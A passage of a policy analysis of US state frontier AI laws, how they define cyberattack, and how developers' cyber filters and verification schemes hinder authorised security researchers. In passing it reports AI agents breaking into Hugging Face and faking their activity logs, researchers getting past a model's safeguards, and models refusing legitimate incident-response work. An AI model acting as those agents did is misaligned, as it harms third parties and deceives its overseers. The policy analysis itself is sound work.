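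The move from assistance to unsupervised conduct was probably the most useful change for penetration testers, but neither the registers nor the letter shows that they asked for it. The committee credited the bill's opponents in general terms without saying who proposed the new wording.

The September amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The July draft had protected both contractors and employees who reported dangerous conduct by a developer. The committee noted that the change left outside "red-teamers" and auditors without whistleblower protection. HackerOne sells red-team testing but did not register a position on the bill.

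The timetable may explain some of the silence. The new cyber wording appeared on 5 September, and the Assembly passed the bill on 12 September. At the hearing on 11 September, each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The warning also suggests that the register carried over views on earlier drafts, so a security company that had objected to the much broader July wording would probably still have been listed.

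This evidence consists of two California registers of supporters and opponents, and one joint letter. It does not include either state's lobbying disclosures, which might show private contacts, or the memoranda that interest groups sent to legislators in Albany. New York's bill texts do not list supporters and opponents. It is therefore unknown whether security companies or researchers lobbied on the RAISE Act, what they asked for, or whether they influenced the amendments.

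### What HackerOne and CrowdStrike told the White House

HackerOne did comment on AI regulation that autumn, but in a letter to the White House science office dated 27 October 2025. Newsom had signed SB 53 four weeks earlier, and the RAISE Act was waiting for Hochul's decision. HackerOne described itself as a leader in "offensive security solutions" and listed penetration testing among its services, so it had a commercial interest in what models would do for testers.

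The letter was about a different problem, the legal risk to people who test AI systems. In April 2024, HackerOne had asked the Justice Department to extend its charging policy to such work. The letter pointed out that the department had supported a copyright exemption for researchers who test generative AI for bias, and called for the White House to lead an interagency effort to protect good-faith AI research more widely. It did not mention SB 53, the RAISE Act or cyber capability triggers, or ask developers to let testers use models on clients' systems.

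That silence is weak evidence of indifference to the state laws. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) had asked which existing federal rules unnecessarily hindered AI, so a complaint about California would have been off topic. HackerOne's published list of policy comments is slightly better evidence. It places the October letter directly between a submission to the Defense Department and a January 2026 submission to NIST, and shows no comment on either state's law in that period.

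The security vendor CrowdStrike came closer to the researchers' objection in a filing to the same office on the same day, *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (CrowdStrike, 2025). It warned that rules not "narrowly tailored" to specific harms could affect good uses of AI such as cybersecurity, and it wanted governments to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. But it named no frontier AI law, and the uses it described were mostly detecting intruders, scanning for weaknesses and deciding which flaws to fix first. A company could do much of that work with a model that refused to write exploits.

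CrowdStrike's main example was guidance on financial models, issued in 2011 by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. The guidance covered models that make financial decisions affecting individuals, but some banks apply it to every product that uses AI, including security software. CrowdStrike complained about having to describe all the algorithms in its products. This meant more paperwork, but no defender lost access to a tool. Cautious companies had applied a rule to security products it was not written for, and researchers fear developers will respond to frontier AI laws in the same way.

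## The state laws of 2026 and the call for an authorisation test

The disclose.io project set out that fear most fully in August 2026, in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. It reviewed ten state bills, four of them already law, and found no duties on researchers and no safe harbour for authorised work that uses a frontier model.

According to the project, such laws could still affect testers through the developer's safety framework. A law that lists cyberattack as a catastrophic risk requires the developer to track hacking ability in its framework, and a tracked risk needs safeguards. Those safeguards stop testers as well as criminals, because a provider often cannot tell which of them sent a request. Draft guidance from NIST also describes this difficulty.

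Disclose.io takes these steps from the statutes and the NIST draft. It adds that state laws make developers stricter than they already were, and labels this step an inference. The label is fair, but the whole objection depends on that step, and disclose.io claims only that the laws give developers a reason never to relax their existing refusals. Good evidence would be a developer that kept or tightened a refusal because of a state law, but disclose.io names none. Its post ends by inviting researchers whom a filter has blocked during authorised work to get in touch.

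### Michigan, California and Connecticut

Michigan's HB 4668, a pending bill that Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June 2025, has the broadest wording of the three. Its list of critical risks includes "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" (Michigan Legislature, *House Bill No. 4668*, 2025). The bill does not define a cyberattack, and this wording applies whether or not anyone supervised the model. A model that merely points out the missing size check to an intruder has assisted him. Illinois HB 3506, also pending, has the same phrase but covers any "foreseeable and non-trivial" risk, whereas Michigan's bill requires a "foreseeable and material" one.

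Michigan's phrase is a little narrower than Disclose.io's reading, which has it covering any assistance at all. When another person inflicts the harm, the bill counts it only if the developer's activities made doing so "substantially easier or more likely". A model that tidied the grammar in an extortion note would probably not meet that test. The limit gives less protection to developers of models that find flaws nobody else has found, which are the kind defenders most want. The drafters also listed this limit separately from the words about cyberattack, so a court might have to decide how the two fit together.

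Michigan's bill would make large developers measure their models' hacking ability often and publish a report on their risk assessments at least every 90 days. If the situation had changed since the previous report, the new one would have to assess, for each type of critical risk, the model that would be most dangerous without safeguards, whether or not the developer had released it. An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation.

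California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the Massachusetts Senate's bill all count only unsupervised cyberattacks. California's law does not define "cyberattack", but the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mention "malicious uses and malfunctions" and give AI-enabled hacking as an example. A court could infer from this that legislators had in mind hostile or accidental intrusions, not a security test that a hospital had paid for.

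Connecticut starts from California's formula and adds a definition of a cyberattack. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as Public Act 26-15, access to a computer, network or stored information is a cyberattack if it is "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" and it also "impair[s] the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. Disclose.io recommends that other states adopt the authorisation element to distinguish attackers from testers.

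The definition has a much narrower effect in Connecticut than disclose.io suggests. It applies only to section 2 of the act, which protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports by 1 January 2027. Disclose.io lists Connecticut among the states that require a published safety framework, but section 2 contains no such duty. The penalty for breaking section 2 is at most $1,000 per violation. The definition therefore affects which dangers an employee can safely report, not which hacking risks a developer must plan for, so Connecticut's law does not yet provide evidence on whether an authorisation test makes developers more willing to help testers.

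### Four cases

The three texts differ on whether four common kinds of security work could count as a cyberattack as each text describes it. The table leaves the harm thresholds aside.

| | Michigan HB 4668 | California SB 53 | Connecticut Public Act 26-15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led test with a signed scope | Unclear, because the bill does not define "cyberattack" | No, because a human supervises | No, because a human supervises and the owner has agreed |
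| Autonomous scanner under the same scope | Unclear, for the same reason | Unclear, because nobody may be supervising | No, while the scanner stays within the scope |
| Researcher testing a personal copy | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Good-faith probing of a live system without permission | Quite possibly | No if a human directs it; possibly if an agent works alone | Only if an agent works alone and impairs something |
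| Harm threshold | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50, or more than $1 billion | More than 50, or more than $1 billion |

Suppose a hospital hires a tester and signs a scope that covers its image-upload server. She asks a model to find the missing size check and write a file that exploits it, then runs the file herself. In Michigan the model has plainly assisted her, so the remaining question is whether a test that the hospital ordered is a "cyberattack". In ordinary English it isn't, but a developer's lawyer in Michigan would have only that ordinary meaning to rely on. In California the lawyer could point to the tester's supervision, and in Connecticut to the hospital's permission as well.

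Suppose she starts an agent in the evening, goes home and reads its findings the next morning. Disclose.io says that such a scanner has no meaningful human oversight while it runs. If so, only California's threshold would exclude the test. But the claim about oversight is debatable, because she chose the targets and set the limits, and she may have arranged for an alarm to wake her if a server stopped responding. SB 53 does not specify whether supervision has to be continuous.

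Connecticut's wording avoids the problem as long as the agent stays within the authorised scope. If the agent follows a link from the hospital's server to a supplier's payment system and crashes it, the agent has exceeded its authorisation and impaired a system while nobody was watching. The accident would then fall outside the provision only if the harm were below the threshold. An authorisation test therefore covers the work a tester planned better than it covers an agent's mistakes, and agents that work for hours on their own have more chances to make them.

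A researcher who installs the upload program on her own laptop has the easiest case, since she attacks nobody and can authorise access to her own machine. The program's maker might object that its licence forbids reverse engineering, and Connecticut's text does not specify who grants authorisation or whether a licence can limit it. The maker's objection looks weak when the only computer she could crash is hers. It gets stronger if the program depends on the maker's online service and her tests reach that service, because that live system belongs to someone else.

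A researcher may suspect that a clinic's website has the same flaw and send it a test picture without asking. Michigan's wording is the worst for her, because she used a model and had no permission. California's is better, because she directs the model, which puts her probe outside the definition whether or not the clinic approves.

Connecticut's authorisation element does not protect her, but human supervision excludes her probe, as in California. The impairment element also excludes it if the clinic's data and systems are unharmed. If an agent probed the site unattended, only the impairment element could exclude the probe. The picture-upload flaw overwrites memory, and testing it could easily crash the booking system for an hour. None of this affects the criminal law on hacking, under which she may still have committed an offence.

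Because Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack requires impairment, it would not cover an agent that copied a million patient records and altered nothing. The act lists theft separately, and that might cover the copying, but a legislature that borrowed the whole definition would have to check that its own theft provision covered it too.

### How much the harm thresholds settle

All four cases fall far below the thresholds, as disclose.io concedes, but that depends heavily on how high the thresholds are set. Michigan's House Fiscal Agency, which analyses bills for legislators, misprinted HB 4668's damage threshold as $1.0 million instead of $1 billion. One ransomware attack on a hospital could exceed the smaller figure.

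California officials have since given the best evidence of how high the thresholds are. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the July intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If an unauthorised break-in by hundreds of agents did not meet the threshold, a penetration test ordered by a client would not meet it either.

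Snow's statement was about incident reports, but the researchers' objection is about safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a report when someone has died or been injured after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, or when a catastrophic risk has materialised. The only incident that must be reported without such harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The framework has to address what a model "could" do, so an incident too small to report can still show that the model has reached a dangerous level of skill.

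Less than a month after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, it said that a coming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger controls. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, described the change as costly for the company. The episode supports disclose.io's point that developers act on capability well before anyone suffers a billion dollars of damage. It doesn't show a state law taking a tool away from testers, because OpenAI set the threshold itself and the controls Quiroz-Gutierrez described were on internal work.

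It is also a mistake to compare the size of one test with the threshold, because SB 53 concerns whether a developer's release of a model could materially contribute to a catastrophe, and the developer has to answer for everyone who will use it. A developer may decide that the model should not write working exploits because one user in ten million might use them to attack a power grid. The hospital's tester then gets the same refusal, even though her own work could never cause a catastrophe. The threshold limits what the law covers, so these laws do not restrict vulnerability research directly, but it does not determine how much caution a developer will think prudent.

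Officials do not agree that the Hugging Face intrusion fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, introduced a bill on 7 December to strengthen the law. Her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) calls it "unclear" whether the past year's incidents met the threshold. She has some grounds for doubt, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. SB 53's entry on deception excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was about cybersecurity. The deception would still have had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk to be reportable.

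Her bill, AB 1, would extend reporting to the summer's incidents and cut the normal deadline from 15 days to 24 hours. Large developers would also have to accept evaluators assigned by the state, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders. Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would bring more companies under the state's rules. If AB 1 passes, the argument from high thresholds will be much weaker for incident reports. The office's summary mentions no change to the 50-casualty and $1 billion figures in the definition of catastrophic risk, and no protection for authorised testing.

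OpenAI had already asked for something similar. It opposed SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it proposed that developers be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition includes no minimum number of casualties or sum of money and no reference to permission, so it covers a successful penetration test as well as a criminal intrusion.

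OpenAI's proposal would not apply to the hospital's tester, because it concerns models that a company is still training or evaluating. It could affect a developer that evaluates a new model on a client's network with the client's consent. The greater danger is that legislators might reuse the phrase in a rule for released models. They could add "without authorisation" now and lose nothing, because the proposal would still cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which had no permission.

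Other proposals go in the same direction. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, recommends that California ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Each reduction from the billion-dollar figure brings the laws closer to the scale of ordinary security work, where a definition without an authorisation test matters more, even though it is reasonable to want to hear about such incidents.

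Developers can also face legal action when they fall outside the statutory thresholds. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the intrusion, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to it. A company may well conclude that weak safeguards are risky even when no frontier AI law applies. This weakens disclose.io's inference as much as the argument from the thresholds, because developers would still have this reason for caution if those laws were better drafted.

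### What disclose.io asked for

Disclose.io asked legislators to add Connecticut's authorisation element to their definitions of a cyberattack. The change would help most in Michigan, where it would exclude both the human-led test and the overnight scanner without any argument over the ordinary meaning of "cyberattack". In California, New York and Illinois, it would resolve only whether the scanner is excluded, because supervision already excludes the human-led test.

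An authorisation test would not help a developer work out who has permission, so a developer that refuses exploit requests for fear of impostors would still have that fear under the new definition.

Disclose.io also proposed copying only the words about authorisation, not those about impairment. Michigan's definition would then clearly cover a researcher who lets an agent probe a clinic's website without permission, even if the probe is harmless, whereas the present text leaves room for doubt. Many independent researchers work uninvited, so a project that advocates for them would do better to ask for both elements.

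Disclose.io proposes adding a sentence to each bill stating that nothing in the act requires a developer to "restrict, refuse or monitor" the use of a model for good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test. It admits that the acts don't require this even without the sentence, but wants to give a company's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asks why the company allows security-related requests. This benefit is plausible in Michigan, whose bill would require an auditor to examine the developer's compliance every year.

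The proposed clause is weaker than the safe harbour that disclose.io complains is missing. Under a safe harbour, according to disclose.io, a developer "may not treat that test as misuse". The proposed clause would let the developer refuse every request from testers. It would also leave the developer open to lawsuits by third parties, as disclose.io acknowledges.

Drafters would have good reason to object to the word "monitor", because monitoring is one of the few ways a provider can discover that a supposed test has moved on to a company that never agreed to it. If a developer's framework promises to monitor all use of its model for hacking, SB 53 requires the developer to keep that promise. The new sentence might excuse the developer whenever a user was in fact authorised, but the developer could not know that without monitoring. A clause limited to restricting and refusing would avoid this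 problem and keep most of the benefit.

Finally, disclose.io asked developers to publish research-access policies that explain what a "vetted" researcher is. Several companies already run programmes for outside researchers. A written standard would show researchers without an employer what evidence they need, such as a record of credited flaw reports, and let them complain if a company ignored its own criteria. This would probably help working testers more than either change to the statutes, and companies could do it without a legislative vote.

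Under such a policy, however, the company would vouch for a person, who could have an excellent record and still lack permission for a particular target. The policy would also be voluntary unless the company put it in its safety framework. California's attorney general could then enforce it, which may be why a cautious company would prefer to publish it elsewhere.

Disclose.io worries that legislators are starting to trust only institutions. One New York bill, S 10373, would make large developers hire outside verifiers, whom the state would accredit from 2029. The Massachusetts Senate's text requires an independent evaluation of each catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. Disclose.io concedes that these provisions check developers' compliance and do not decide who may use a model, so they are weak evidence of a trend against independent researchers. Under another New York bill, S 10456,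 the regulator would have to consult "academia, researchers" when it writes minimum standards for safety frameworks, which could give independent researchers a say.

No drafter or developer is known to have answered the three requests in public. The Office of Emergency Services came closest when it said that SB 53 does not make every cyber incident reportable, but it was explaining its handling of OpenAI rather than responding to researchers. OpenAI's own proposals left out defenders' access to models. In Michigan, a witness quoted in MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI* warned that AI "increasingly behaves in ways that its creators struggle to control", which concerns models acting alone more than people using them to hack.

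### Where the measures stood in December 2026

Four of the ten bills are law, and none of them has gained a safe harbour for security research. For most of the pending bills, the latest known status is the one disclose.io recorded on 24 August.

| Measure | How it treats cyberattack | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Unsupervised cyberattack, undefined | In force since 1 January 2026; AB 1 would amend it |
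| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Unsupervised cyberattack, defined by lack of authorisation and by impairment | Section 2 in force since 1 October 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same formula as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same formula as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Massachusetts S 3228 | Same formula as California | In conference with the House's H 5576 from 30 July |
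| Michigan HB 4668 | Cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model | In a House committee since 19 March |
| Illinois HB 3506 | Same phrase as Michigan | In the House Rules Committee since April 2025 |
| New Jersey A 5275 / S 4446 | Does not name cyberattack; covers autonomous crimes, with a threshold of 25 deaths | Pending in August |
| New York S 10373 | Outside verification of developers | In a Senate committee in August |
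| New York S 10456 | Minimum standards for safety frameworks | In a Senate committee in August |

The Connecticut date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *AI system design and risk-management regulation in Act Concerning Online Safety*.

Disclose.io called the Michigan definition the most valuable single fix on its list, partly because it thought the bill was moving. There is little sign of that in the record. In September 2025 the House Judiciary Committee recommended sending HB 4668 to the Committee on Communications and Technology, according to the Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House* (2025). On 19 March 2026 the House removed the bill from committee and sent it back to Communications and Technology. It did the same with another bill, HB 4538, that day, according to LegiPlex's *Michigan House Bill HB4538*, which looks more like routine administration than an effort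 to pass either bill.

LegiList's *HB 4668* shows no later action. The bill's duties were to begin on 1 January 2026, so legislators would have to amend it. It will lapse if it does not pass before the 2025–2026 session ends, and the two New York committee bills have the same deadline. Researchers who want an authorisation test in either state may soon have to ask the sponsors of new bills to include one.

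Pennsylvania offers a chance to influence the definition at an earlier stage. On 13 August, Representatives Shusterman and Scott circulated a memo seeking co-sponsors for a frontier AI bill. The memo opened with an AI-enabled cyberattack and proposed safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, but the bill had no text, and so no definition to correct, when disclose.io wrote.

Congress could make much of this state drafting irrelevant. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which went to two House committees in July, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. As of late August, it had no hearing date and no provision on security research. If it or a successor passed, a federal definition of a cyberattack could become the one that matters to developers, and disclose.io wants that definition to include the authorisation element too.

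## How legal duties reach defenders through model safeguards

Researchers object that a law's mention of cyberattack leads developers to address it in their safety frameworks, and then to adopt cyber safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and account limits) that stop defenders as well as attackers. Developers plainly did adopt such safeguards in 2026, and the safeguards did stop defenders, but it is much harder to show that a frontier AI law was the cause.

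### Why filters catch defenders

In January 2025, eight months before Newsom signed SB 53, NIST's US AI Safety Institute published a second draft of its voluntary guidance on misuse of AI models, known as AI 800-1. In an appendix on hacking, NIST acknowledged that harmful and harmless requests look much alike "in the absence of additional context about a user's intent or authorization". A company may be unable to stop all harmful requests without blocking some legitimate work.

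The picture-upload program's maintainer, a hired tester and a thief could all paste its code into a model and ask it, in the same words, to find the flaw. A provider learns more by watching an account for weeks, but NIST expected monitoring to have the same problem, because a security researcher's history also resembles an attacker's. It suggested giving verified organisations a new model first, so that they could fix flaws before others looked for them. It added that this would help less where administrators patch slowly or old systems no longer receive patches.

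NIST also sketched a way to estimate how much risk a model adds. If a model automates a task that takes up 20 per cent of an attacker's time, each attack takes 80 per cent as long, so the attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. The added risk is then a quarter of the present damage from such attacks. NIST warned that real effects would rarely be this simple.

The example leaves out what defenders do with the same model. If they used it to prevent a fifth of the damage, the two effects would cancel out, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. NIST called for more study of when defensive uses can offset offensive ones. A company that left out defensive uses would overestimate the risk and have no estimate of how much its filters hinder defenders.

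### What the companies measure and block

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had published frameworks that treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the group's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Most of their thresholds concern models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or that can run a whole attack without human help. Nearly every company also treats discovering zero-days as a major marker.

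These thresholds are high, but they describe skills that security firms sell. Amazon's covers a model that materially helps moderately skilled people, a group that includes junior penetration testers, to find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation. One of Meta's covers the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, which a large client might pay a testing team to attempt. Google DeepMind's is less concrete and covers a model that helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

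Once a model reaches a threshold, the companies train it to refuse some requests, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) and watch accounts for patterns of abuse. The Forum's example of a suspicious pattern is a user who asks many questions in an hour about increasingly specific exploit techniques. A tester working her way into a client's server would do the same, and the Forum lists flagging harmless research as one of the weaknesses of monitoring. The Forum also says companies must weigh the benefits to defenders, a step the EU code does not include, but it offers no method.

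Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the clearest account of how a company sets its filters. Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. For Fable 5, released on 9 June, Anthropic made this margin much larger than for any earlier model so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. It knew that the larger margin would frustrate users.

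Vulnerability research falls in the ambiguous category that Anthropic intends to block, so a researcher's refused request may have been blocked intentionally. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

In an example from OpenAI, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a proof of concept for a published flaw. OpenAI describes this as a defensive task, meant to check a fix inside an authorised environment. The sample request mentions neither the fix nor any permission, so a filter has little information to show that the request is defensive. The standard version of the model flags the conversation or declines to write the exploit, and the user sees a notice about applying for verified access.

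### Who can get fuller access

OpenAI began its verification scheme on 5 February 2026, alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced stronger safeguards for all users and a pilot giving defenders fuller access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August the company offered vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and expanded Daybreak, its programme for giving them cyber models and tools.

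Anthropic publishes more detailed conditions. A July version of its help page divided blocked work into two kinds. Ransomware development and mass data theft stayed blocked even for users who applied to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive security tools were blocked by default, but defenders could apply to do them. The program has had three tiers since 6 October.

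| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and similar targets |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Number of users | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
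| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

An independent researcher can get Defense Access with a paid plan, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. She can use it for bug bounties and for reporting flaws she finds on her own initiative. But Anthropic reserves exploit development for the Red Team tier, which individuals cannot join. The file that opens the calculator could be allowed under Defense Access or restricted to the Red Team tier, because it confirms that the flaw is real but is also a working exploit.

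A self-employed penetration tester has a harder time qualifying. She could apply as a business, but unless a small firm has an industry accreditation, a recent credit for a published vulnerability or similar proof, it needs at least two certified testers, a year of registration and evidence of recent work. Every applicant for this tier must also confirm that it uses background checks, controls on outbound network traffic and other measures. A large testing company probably has all this in place already. The Forum had warned in February that smaller organisations may lack the resources to pass strict vetting.

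Client work requires a further approval, because each tier covers only an organisation's own systems and its independent research. Usually, the testing firm's staff operate the model and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. The model may still refuse permitted tasks from approved users, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

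Anthropic's conditions include a version of the authorisation test that state legislators have mostly left out. An in-house testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic accepts this confirmation when the team applies and does not ask to see a signed scope before each job. The published criteria largely meet disclose.io's request that developers explain what a "vetted" researcher is.

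Verification disadvantages people who prefer to work under a pseudonym. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security practitioner Helton compares the scheme to banks' identity checks on customers. Helton also argues that Anthropic's filters treat security commands much as banks treat activity that departs from a customer's normal pattern. The comparison is fair, though a bank can usually see who received a payment, while a model provider may not know who owns the server under test.

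HackerOne's safe harbour does not help a tester whom these filters block. It covers people who examine AI systems. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it opened a HackerOne programme for the same group to report ways around the model's cyber safeguards. Neither the safe harbour nor the programme requires a company to verify a tester or unblock her work on a client's network.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

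The best-documented harm to a defender comes from the July intrusion into Hugging Face. The company wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct what the intruder had done, list the credentials it had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This meant sending a model large amounts of genuine attack code. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that commercial providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not tell a responder from an attacker.

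Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. In a later report, Hugging Face identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026).

The account is credible and specific, but Hugging Face did not state how many requests failed or how much time it lost, and its investigation succeeded. The company was unusually well prepared because it distributes open-weight models and its staff know how to run them. A hospital would have found the switch much harder. Hugging Face's advice to have a capable model ready on one's own infrastructure also suits its commercial interests. The company said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

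Anthropic's Defense Access now covers incident response and malware analysis, so a company could avoid some of these refusals by enrolling before an attack. Applying after an attack would be slow, since even the two-day target is longer than Hugging Face's whole analysis took. Verified users must also normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, so the attacker's data and the credentials in it stayed on Hugging Face's own systems.

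Axios reported in August that many other defenders were also experiencing high refusal rates across frontier models. Anthropic's early figure looks much lower. Fable 5's classifiers sent users to the weaker model in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*. But that figure covers all sessions, including those spent drafting letters or planning holidays. If security work made up 2 per cent of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt every one of those sessions and the total could still be under 5 per cent. A useful measure would be the share of legitimate security requests that the model refused, for each type of task.

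### The misuse that providers face

Providers have serious misuse to guard against. On 4 June, Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of an attack, from studying targets to stealing data (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He also said that less skilled criminals had developed and sold ransomware written by AI. Meserole represents the companies that built the models, so he has reason to stress that they take the danger seriously, but he has little obvious reason to exaggerate their customers' crimes.

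Meserole expected the greatest effect on small water, energy and health organisations and local governments. Skilled attackers may have ignored them because each one was worth little effort, but automation reduces the effort an attack takes. He recognised that this is also an argument for giving defenders good tools, since these organisations can rarely afford many security staff.

The models' hacking skills have grown quickly. Meserole told the subcommittee that a version of GPT-5.5 had solved a complex practice network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking test. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level in the company's framework. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how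 to exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A provider that offered such a model to anonymous users with no restrictions would help attackers far more than the maker of an ordinary scanner does. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI at first limited Astra to defensive tasks such as reviewing code, blocked it from creating exploits, and planned to give trusted users wider access through Daybreak. These limits restricted what vulnerability researchers could do with the company's best model, but the test results gave OpenAI a good reason to impose them.

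The case for safeguards is weaker when attackers can easily get the same abilities elsewhere. Meserole warned that foreign companies train their models on the answers of American ones, which copies the skills without the safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the resulting models once a company releases them openly. A filter on a hosted model then does little to stop an attacker, but it can still considerably hinder a defender whose employer forbids the unfiltered model or has no machine able to run it.

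### A government order that tightened a filter

In June 2026 the US government caused a company to block more security work, but through export controls rather than a frontier AI law. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for selected defenders, after the government approved their access on 26 June. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July.

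The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in making the report look harmless, but its results are specific enough for others to check.

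Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop judged that the restrictions would probably make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the export controls after Anthropic agreed to steps to limit abuse of the model's cyber capabilities.

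Security researchers objected quickly and under their own names. CyberScoop reported that dozens signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". One signatory, Katie Moussouris, had given technical advice on the Wassenaar controls. CyberScoop quoted her calling the new restrictions "heavy handed" and "misguided". No comparable group appears in the registers for SB 1047 or SB 53. The difference makes sense because the order took away a working tool overnight, while those bills threatened at most a gradual loss.

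The order's legal basis was uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order. Harvard Law Review found it odd that the Commerce Department had cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries when the order covered foreign nationals from all countries. The department also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

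This episode supports part of the researchers' argument. Officials treated a model's ability to find flaws as a danger, and Anthropic responded with a filter that catches more legitimate work. But the order put far more pressure on the company than anything in SB 53, which leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. The order cut off two products at once, had no threshold of deaths or damage, and gave Anthropic a reason to satisfy officials quickly.

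The new classifier may also have affected Hugging Face, which tried Fable about two weeks after Anthropic restored it. But the earlier version might well have blocked the same attack logs, because Fable 5 already had its unusually large safety margin before the order, and Opus refused the work too.

### Whether frontier AI laws changed the safeguards

If a frontier AI law contributed to Anthropic's refusals of Hugging Face's requests, the most likely ones are SB 53 and the EU's rules, which already applied in July 2026. Companies also prepare for laws before they take effect, so a law not yet in force could have contributed too.

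| Date | Law or government action | Change in safeguards or access |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | EU publishes final code; Newsom signs SB 53 | |
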